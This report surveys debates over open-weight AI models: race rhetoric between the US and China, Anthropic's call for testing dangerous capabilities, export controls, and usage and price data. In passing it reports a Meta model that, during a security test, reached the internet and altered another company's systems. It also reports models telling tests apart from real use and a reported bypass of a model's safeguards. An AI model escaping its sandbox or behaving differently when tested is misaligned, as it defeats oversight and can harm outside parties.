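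People who hold the national view can therefore support both subsidies for American open models and bans on Chinese ones. Brookings also wants America to lead in open models, but it opposes such bans. It compares them to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices for American buyers, reduced innovation and left Chinese manufacturers to grow faster in other countries. It argues that the best response to strong foreign competitors is to innovate faster, and that bans weaken the incentive to do so.

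On the national view, a country also has less reason to publish models as it moves ahead. A trailing country can win users by giving away models it would struggle to sell, but a leading country has more to lose because its rivals can download the weights as easily as its customers can. American open models would be available to Chinese developers too, and the Manhattan Institute's condition that releases must not threaten developers' intellectual property already limits what American developers would publish. China may soon face the same choice, now that the gap is small and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access.

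## The view that treating AI as a race does harm

Politicians who want national advantage usually assume that the United States and China are in a race. Critics think talking this way is itself harmful. They argue that people who expect AI to have a single winner come to see secrecy, weak rules and a refusal to cooperate as sensible, and that much of the resulting harm falls on outsiders. Most of these critics accept competition between companies, and even between countries.

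### Competition, races and race rhetoric

In market competition, companies try to win customers with better or cheaper products. Several can do well at once, and nobody wins for good.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss a race for a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate every rival. Some people expect this advantage to go to whoever first controls artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most capable humans at every mental task. The paper points out that countries trying to grow richer are not in a race of this kind, because no level of wealth ends the contest. A government racing for AGI puts its own developers' speed above almost everything else, avoids rules that might slow them, and tries to slow its rival's developers.

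Race rhetoric, or race framing, needs no such prize. Politicians can use it when companies are merely competing for customers.

A race can make risks seem worth taking that wouldn't be in a normal market. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* observes that nobody in a normal market builds a product with a 50% chance of exploding. A government that believes its rival's victory would be fatal might build it anyway.

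The fact that many companies are building AI very fast does not show that speed is their best strategy, even if they care only about themselves. AI Impacts, a research group, compares AI developers to people who play chess at a tournament that gives prizes only for checkers.

Racing is hard to separate from ordinary competition. An AI company that believes only one company will survive is under more pressure to cut its tests short, but a company without that belief can also do so just to launch first.

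### How the race story spread

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both describing AI development as a race and actually racing could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They wrote the paper in November 2017, the year China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. They thought the race story had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, but suggested that researchers look for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

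CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise warned that describing AI as an "arms race" misrepresented its risks and created new ones. It quoted Vladimir Putin's claim that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS now warns about dependence on Chinese models.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors have since traced how American companies used the story of a race with China, and one of them summarised the findings in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website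 paid for by Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* found the same argument in disputes over antitrust law, privacy and public subsidies. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, also noticed that within about two years, leading developers went from promising to benefit all humanity to describing AI as a struggle between nations.

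This record shows how often companies used the argument, but not how many decisions depended on it or how many executives believed it. Transformer acknowledges that some were sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, paid for some of the institutions that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China.

The idea of an AI race has also supported opposite policies, because people disagree about what winning would mean. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts military victory, which calls for keeping the best systems away from rivals, with economic victory, which it likens to securing oil. Biden's officials feared that China might reach AGI first and restricted its access to chips. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, thought America would win if the world ran on American technology,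 so he wanted to export it. Anthropic supported tighter chip controls and Nvidia opposed them, but both said their policy would help America stay ahead.

Critics also doubt that China is racing for AGI. According to Transformer, China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Chinese developers have spent far less than American ones. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

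### From the story to the harm

If AI is a race with one winner, a rival's gain is a loss for the United States, even when Americans benefit from it too. Critics think this view causes several harms.

One harm of racing is secrecy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing developers to hide research that competitors might copy, which also keeps the public from judging the risks.

Another harm is duplicated work, since researchers who cannot see one another's results have to repeat them. The best-documented example is weak evidence that racing causes this. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott, a former American diplomat, describes five American agencies that ran overlapping projects on trustworthy AI in one year. Scott blames the lack of a single federal plan, so the duplication may have had nothing to do with competition with China.

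There is better evidence that talk of a race weakens regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said America would beat China by innovating faster, not by adopting European-style regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson object that governments weigh the benefits of drugs, chemicals and cars against their dangers. They think the race story exempts AI from the same scrutiny, because any rule that slows an American company seems to help China.

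Treating AI as a race also harms international cooperation. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international rules on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safety measures in China. Transformer, which reported both episodes, also reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, so the rhetoric had not ruled cooperation out.

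Many of the people an AI race would harm have no part in it. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's view that the American government leaves the race between its companies unregulated largely because of its race with China, and that only an agreement between the two countries would make it possible to control the companies. If he is right, the rivalry between the two governments is partly to blame when a badly tested American model harms someone.

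*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the gravest version of the argument. The racing country might lose, it might provoke a war, or everyone might lose control of the AI. They think racing makes war more likely because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge its strength or fear that the other is about to overtake it. They doubt that either side would readily attack the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons and leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They worry more about losing control, because developers who fear losing the race will spend less time making sure that AI pursues the goals people intend, and the consequences would reach even countries that have no AI companies.

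Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing development would slow safety research as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that advanced models help, but argue that racing leaves researchers less time with each one. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before developers replace it. Tests also lose much of their value in a race, because finding a danger helps only if the developer can stop. Some protections, such as laws and treaties, take time however good the AI becomes.

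Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country. They think racing can be the better choice only if the rival also races, whereas supporters of racing believe it is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think each country should try to convince the other that it will not race.

### How a race could slow progress

Racing can make AI advance too fast and also hold it back, because it can speed up work on the strongest models while slowing the science around them and the spread of useful applications.

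Much of AI's progress has come from published work. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson cite this as proof that knowledge leaks, but it also gives a company that thinks it is racing a reason to keep its next discovery to itself. The rest of the field would then have to wait for someone else to find it.

Governments can also cut researchers off from equipment and colleagues. Werner describes how the United States restricted chip exports and some employment in China's chip industry, and China responded by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Both sides then spent heavily on replacing what they could have bought. Yet in *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* (2025), Scott credits the US restrictions with spurring the Chinese work that led to DeepSeek's R1, and Phenomenal World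 (2025) judges them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Critics of export controls often make this point, but it weakens the claim that blocking a rival slows progress overall.

A race can also direct effort to the wrong things. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a racing country to put most of its people and AI systems into raising capabilities and fending off its rival. Werner regards this kind of competition as a worse way to develop technology than a shared effort to benefit everyone. Transformer's account of China suggests the alternative might look like a focus on efficiency and factory uses, though a shortage of chips partly pushed Chinese firms in that direction. Neither Werner nor Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum estimate how much progress would be lost in a race.

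### Replies to the critics

Defenders of rivalry argue first that companies that fear being overtaken invest more, improve their models and cut prices. Scott concedes that the space race produced rapid innovation, and Werner admits that warnings about China have been almost the only way to win support from both American parties for large public investments, including in climate policy.

The critics answer that market competition already rewards better and cheaper products. Arbel and Tokson expect that if politicians stopped talking about a race, companies would keep competing but test more carefully, if only to avoid being sued. Market competition explains price cuts well but public spending less well, because voters may not pay for laboratories and power stations without a rival to beat. The argument also lets critics credit competition with every benefit and blame racing for every harm.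 Companies neglected safety for commercial reasons long before anyone talked about an AI race with China, and they would continue to do so if the talk stopped.

Defenders also argue that renaming a contest does not end it. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* describes how governments are already trying to replace American technology companies and how China is ready to take those companies' place. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would leave time to slow down and make AI safe at the critical moment. Sarah Kreps makes another case for speed in Perry World House's 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is itself dangerous because governments may miscalculate, so reaching AGI sooner could make the world more stable.

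Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead in AI is worth having, as it is in any industry, and would protect it by investing in chips and electricity. But they deny that it can be decisive, because rivals copy so quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those depend on factories and practical skill that are harder to copy. Their argument is weakest if AI starts improving itself, since a small lead might then grow quickly. They expect shortages of chips and electricity to limit that growth.

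Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country would use its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would not attack before America got far enough ahead, and that American leaders would then choose to slow down. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would make that choice.

The hardest question for the critics is how to deal with a rival that will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to answer it, because they think no rival is certain to race and that restraint makes racing less likely. They propose agreements that each side can verify, backed by penalties such as sanctions. They also consider threats to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects, but worry that these could lead to war.

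A central claim of this view is that race rhetoric is self-fulfilling. Werner describes a loop in which American warnings about China frighten Beijing into investing more, which then seems to confirm the warnings. The critics' own evidence counts against a strong version of this claim. Americans have talked about the race since 2017, yet Rendall and colleagues found in October 2026 that China did not appear to be racing for superintelligence. Chip controls have probably influenced Beijing more than speeches have. The rhetoric's effect on American rules is easier to see.

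DeepSeek's and Moonshot's releases are also hard to reconcile with the claim that rivalry makes developers secretive, since rivalry has produced the strongest open models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these companies are not in a race to AGI. In 2025 they cited the many open-weight models near the frontier, low government investment and the movement of researchers between rival companies as evidence that no such race had begun. A country that expected its best model to decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to let a rival download it. On this account, Chinese developers publish models because they are competing for users.

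Race rhetoric has sometimes favoured openness, however. The Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", encouraged open-weight releases as a way to spread American technology. People who fear that a rival will reach AGI first have drawn the opposite conclusion. In a 2024 report for the US government, the consultancy Gladstone AI recommended a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models, with prison as a possible penalty. Whether race rhetoric encourages or discourages open release therefore depends on whether the speaker means a race to spread technology or a race to AGI.

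## The view that dangerous capabilities should limit release

People who hold this view accept open release for most models. They object when a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, because a developer cannot undo the release. Amodei is the most prominent advocate of this view and has the most obvious commercial interest in it. Some researchers and academics who sell no models have reached similar conclusions.

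### Why nobody can correct a release

In June 2026 an Amazon researcher reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the American government responded with an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic objected that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months, but it brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If Anthropic had published the weights, people could have kept using the version with the weaker safeguards.

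The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's Proposals for Regulating Open AI Models*, says that a developer cannot limit how many requests a model answers when it runs on someone else's hardware. The developer of a closed model can keep learning after launch by watching how people try to misuse it, but the developer of an open model has to find the dangers beforehand, including any that appear only when users alter the model.

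A published model cannot be recalled, but people who hold this view see that as a reason to limit release only when the model adds to what attackers can already do. They therefore care more about a model's abilities than about its openness. Mishcon de Reya draws a similar lesson from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, concluding that policymakers should ask how close a model is to the frontier on dangerous capabilities, as well as whether its weights are open.

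### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic published Amodei's statement on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Officials in Washington were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting it. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

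Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This threat does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

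He ranks misuse second. People could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and the models may have serious alignment problems. He does think open-weight models may be riskier in this respect, whichever country they come from.

A ban on American companies using Chinese models would address neither threat. The Chinese army would still have its own models, and the people who plan attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei proposed three other measures:

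- **Chip controls.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. Stronger models take more computing to train, and China makes few advanced chips, so Amodei thinks it cannot overtake America without American hardware. Fewer chips would also mean fewer powerful models beyond the reach of American law.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls. Amodei thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
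- **Mandatory testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have them tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The first two measures would make sense even if nobody published any weights. Only the third governs open release, and Amodei does not assume that open models would fail the tests. He mentions joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

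Amodei's demand for testing was recent. In a June essay, he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws because these "felt like all that was possible". Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, had since made the danger undeniable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his view that governments should treat AI like cars, aircraft or drugs, so that the release of a model that fails high safety standards is "blocked or reversed". A government can reverse the release of a closed model but can only block the release of an open-weight one, so open-weight models have to be tested before release.

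### What Amodei accepts in the companies' letter

Amodei agreed with much of the letter defending open weights that technology companies had published three days earlier. He accepted that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses, and give customers more control. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures should address concerns about distillation, though he considered stopping it more important than the signatories did.

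He disputes the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and worries most about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the speed of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

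The letter is more cautious than this summary. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes the signatories in *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* as writing that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. The signatories and Amodei differ mainly over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The signatories ask the government to avoid premature restrictions, while Amodei wants each powerful model tested before release.

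### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal".

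Nobody can check his motives, but his opposition to the ban counts in his favour, since the ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from its home market. His other proposals could still help Anthropic. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made this complaint in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), where he called the campaign against distillation an "indirect way of eliminating its major existing open source competitors". Officials had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Moonshot denies this, and Lambert judged that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to matter. MacCarthy wants companies with such complaints to take them to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can block infringing imports, instead of asking for national security powers.

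That remedy fits a dispute about intellectual property. Amodei says he worries that distillation helps an authoritarian state catch up, and a trade tribunal is poorly suited to judge that. The evidence that a particular company distilled a particular model matters in either case.

### Releasing models by degrees

Amodei's statement does not address models that are too dangerous to publish but valuable to researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes several degrees of access. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox without receiving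 its weights. Developers would withhold a model altogether if none of these arrangements made it safe, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then never have access to it.

A sandbox's operator can end researchers' access to a model, but researchers who download the weights have a permanent copy, and a single leak can make it public. Meta gave approved researchers the first Llama model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. Limiting downloads to verified researchers therefore suits models whose leak would be harmful but not disastrous.

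Özcan and colleagues want common standards because licences and voluntary restraint have not worked well. Chinese researchers reportedly adapted Llama for military use although its licence forbade this. In May 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of capabilities. Özcan and colleagues concede that the index does not measure what Anthropic was worried about, so the comparison cannot show that R1 was equally dangerous, but it illustrates how little one company's caution can achieve if another publishes a similar model. OpenAI delayed its own open-weight model that summer for safety reasons, but it followed its own rules and had no outside oversight.

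Supporters of release limits would have government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute develop the thresholds and testing methods. A developer could then present a safety case, which is a precise argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. Experts in biology, chemistry and infrastructure would help define the dangers.

Experts may disagree about how urgent a danger is. Two reports in 2025 found that making a biological weapon with AI still required substantial expertise. The US National Academies focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and treated general models as a possible future concern. RAND, a research organisation, tested general models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. A regulator might respond to the first report by monitoring the risk and to the second by restricting releases at once.

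Özcan and colleagues also warn that publishing training data and code along with the weights could make it easier to retrain a model for harmful uses. Fully open-source releases, which give researchers the most to study, might therefore face stricter limits than open-weight ones.

### Testing instead of banning

MacCarthy would allow any model into the American market once it passed tests for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and would let regulators withdraw it if later tests found a flaw. Chinese developers would face the same rule as American ones. He argues that China could hardly call this unfair, because it already requires developers to submit models for a review, mainly of political content, before offering them to the Chinese public.

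The American government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) argues against this exclusion in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, using the example of two Meta models. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the successor from the tests its closed predecessor needed just because Meta planned to publish its weights.

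Researchers at CNAS, writing in Just Security in August, also wanted to begin with testing. They argued that the government should test Chinese models and publish the results, because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation once it is released. By then anyone can download it, so these tests can warn users but cannot prevent the release.

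### What export controls can reach

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. Khawam concludes that these controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints".

American controls have so far covered only closed models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the rule exempted weights that anyone could download. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the exemption, reports that the department thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration abandoned the rule later that year.

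In its June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export for the first time, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order worked because Anthropic controlled that access.

Governments can limit open-weight models by restricting access to chips before training, regulating developers before release, or regulating hosting companies afterwards. In October, Chinese ministries proposed the second approach, drafting export restrictions on the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the draft leaves unclear what counts as exporting a model. American export controls are poorly suited to restricting Chinese models because those models are coming into the United States. MacCarthy found it "puzzling" that officials had considered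 using them this way.

### Objections

Testing an open model after removing its safeguards shows what an attacker could do with it. This better answers the objection that a test of the original may seem pointless if anyone can strip its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes defeat closed models' safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. His reply answers only part of the objection, because a closed developer can still cut off someone who defeats its safeguards.

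Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing even that version could miss dangerous abilities. Unreliable tests are a greater problem for open models because the developer of a closed model can respond to a danger it finds later. This unreliability could justify more caution about publishing models, but it also weakens the claim that testing can settle the dispute.

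Testing may also favour large companies. The news site Forkast wrote that Amodei's measures would create costly requirements that suit established firms. Amodei's exemption covers small developers with weak models, but not a start-up such as Moonshot that competes near the frontier. Public testers could reduce the costs for such a start-up. MacCarthy describes two possible arrangements: an industry body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, and a network of auditors vetted by CAISI.

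A rule that applies the same tests to open and closed models could stop more open releases than closed ones, which would benefit companies like Anthropic. Suppose tests show that an open model and a closed one can both help with a biological weapon. The closed developer can still launch if it blocks dangerous requests and watches for misuse, but the open developer cannot rely on either precaution. Supporters of testing would say that the risks are different, but they need good evidence for that, because the rule would also determine who can compete.

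American rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. Moonshot could publish a model that had failed an American test, and attackers could download it. Amodei's objection to banning Chinese models also applies to MacCarthy's plan, since a rule about market access mostly restricts law-abiding companies. MacCarthy replies that attackers also depend on services such as Hugging Face and American cloud companies, which the government can regulate. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* likewise suggests that hosts should accept foreign open models only with a safety certificate.

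These rules would work best on models as large as Kimi K3, which most users have to rent. But users could rent from hosts outside the United States, and people can run smaller models on their own machines. MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that testing will eventually need China's participation. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too.

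Thresholds also go out of date, as China's draft export rules show. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the rules would cover models that reach certain levels of training computation, have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the size test, but a later model a quarter as large could be just as capable. A ranking keeps up with progress, but it would stop covering a dangerous model that dropped to eleventh place, even though the model was no less dangerous.

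A threshold based on a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, would last longer. Testers would still have to update their methods as models changed and to decide how much help is too much when other published models already give some.

American law may be another obstacle to limiting release. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing scheme should protect free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they publish, and the irreversibility argument supports a rule of that kind.

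## How far open models have widened use and lowered prices

Nobody knows how many people use open models, because anyone can download one and run it without telling its developer. Some researchers count downloads from Hugging Face, which indicate interest but not use. Others count the text that models process on commercial platforms, which leaves out everyone who runs a model privately. Both counts have risen steeply. It is harder to tell whether open models have reached people who would otherwise have used less AI, and whether they have lowered prices further than competition among closed developers alone would have.

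### Counting downloads

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, analysed the company's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted only one download per user per day, so that automatic programs repeatedly fetching the same file would not inflate the total, and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads.

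Some old models still had implausibly high download counts. One popular program for running models, for instance, downloads the same small model whenever its developers test new code. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old when they compared countries and developers.

Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads until late 2022. Among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads, American developers had 15.8%, and individuals with no stated affiliation had 33.8%.

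Many of these individuals adapt or compress models that companies have trained. Compression stores each weight with less precision, so the model fits on a cheaper computer. One online community that repackages other developers' models had 16.4% of the recent downloads. This work is the clearest sign in the download figures that publishing weights widens use, because only the developer of a closed model can compress it to fit a laptop.

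*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a narrower group of about 1,500 language models, leaving out image generators and other specialised tools. It counts 2.04 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion, American ones 723 million and European ones 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million.

Lambert and Brand's method probably exaggerates the growth in downloads. They counted every request for a model's files, including requests from automatic tests, which helps explain how 1,500 models could nearly match the total that Longpre and colleagues found for 851,000. Lambert and Brand also removed unusual spikes from the figures up to July 2025 but not from later ones, which may account for some of the sixfold rise. Elsewhere, their report puts the total above 3 billion. The method also undercounts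 use, since a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download. Lambert and Brand trust the trend more than the totals because adaptations and paid use have also grown.

About three-quarters of the counted downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Kimi K3 is about 7,000 times the size of the median model. Automatic tests and the large number of small models explain part of their lead in downloads, but the typical download still has little connection to competition among frontier models.

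### Counting tokens

AI models process text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and most services charge by the token. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of open and closed models through one account. It passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, focusing on the year to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in it. They could see when each request arrived, which model handled it and how many tokens it used, but not its text. Open models' share of all tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. The share of Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% in some weeks of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Use rose after major releases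 and stayed higher, which suggests developers kept using the new models after trying them.

Customers also moved between open models. In late 2024 two DeepSeek models handled more than half of all open-model tokens, and a year later no open model handled more than a quarter. This supports the claim that published weights reduce lock-in, at least for customers who have chosen a marketplace designed to make switching easy.

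Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures because they thought its customers and choice of models too limited, and its rankings tilted towards models that developers cannot easily buy elsewhere. The platform also attracts people comparing prices, so its figures probably overstate open models' share of what customers buy. But the figures leave out organisations that run open models on their own machines, and nobody knows how many tokens those organisations process. They also leave out chatbot subscriptions and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

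### The savings that users passed up

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and earned about 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23, about 87% less. Open models still scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science questions. Among models with similar prices and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open ones were used between 63% and 88% less.

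Their best-known figure is the $24.8 billion that users worldwide could have saved in 2025. They calculated it in steps:

1. For each week from June to August, they looked for closed models that had a better and cheaper open rival, meaning one that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less.
2. They worked out what customers would have paid if everyone using those closed models had moved to the open rival. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing between suitable rivals.
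3. The moves would have cut spending on OpenRouter by between 57.4% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%.
4. They applied the median to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion for the year. Multiplying $35.1 billion by 70.6% gives $24.8 billion.

The size of the market is the least certain part of the estimate. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed technical leaders at 150 companies and estimated spending of $8.6 billion in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue assumed that spending would keep growing exponentially, so that customers would have spent about three times as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The total saving would be $20.1 billion with this market estimate and the lowest rate of saving, and $48.3 billion with the largest of their three market estimates and the highest rate. All of these totals assume that the rest of the world buys AI as OpenRouter's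 customers do, although the platform handled about 1% of the market or less.

Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used*, that the estimate also leaves out switching costs, which differ greatly between users. These costs, such as rewriting instructions and tests for a new model, contribute to lock-in. Companies may also value things that benchmarks do not measure, such as reliability or a supplier that accepts legal responsibility when something goes wrong. In that case, some of the $24.8 billion is money they chose to spend on those benefits.

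Nagle and Yue also met organisations that wrongly believed an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model running on their own machines could pass their questions to China.

Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers could have made some of the savings by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper closed one.

By the same study's estimate, users of open models would otherwise have had to spend an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year on the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. That saving is at most 3.5% of the market. The estimate leaves out private use, the value of being able to adapt a model, and any pressure that open models put on closed models' prices. Even so, it is a better measure of what open models achieved in 2025 than the larger figure, which describes unrealized savings.

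Nagle is also the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the July 2026 letter. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025), an article for the foundation, cites the unrealized savings as a reason to teach companies about open models.

### The reversal of 2026

Customers soon began to switch. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Bank of Italy economist Taboga compared total use of OpenRouter with use of the closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

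| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | The four companies' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The remaining 77% in July included closed models from other companies. The investor Tunguz put open models at 69.1% of tokens in a recent count that separated them from closed ones. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* cites a report that Chinese open models alone rose from 4.5% of business use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by about August 2026.

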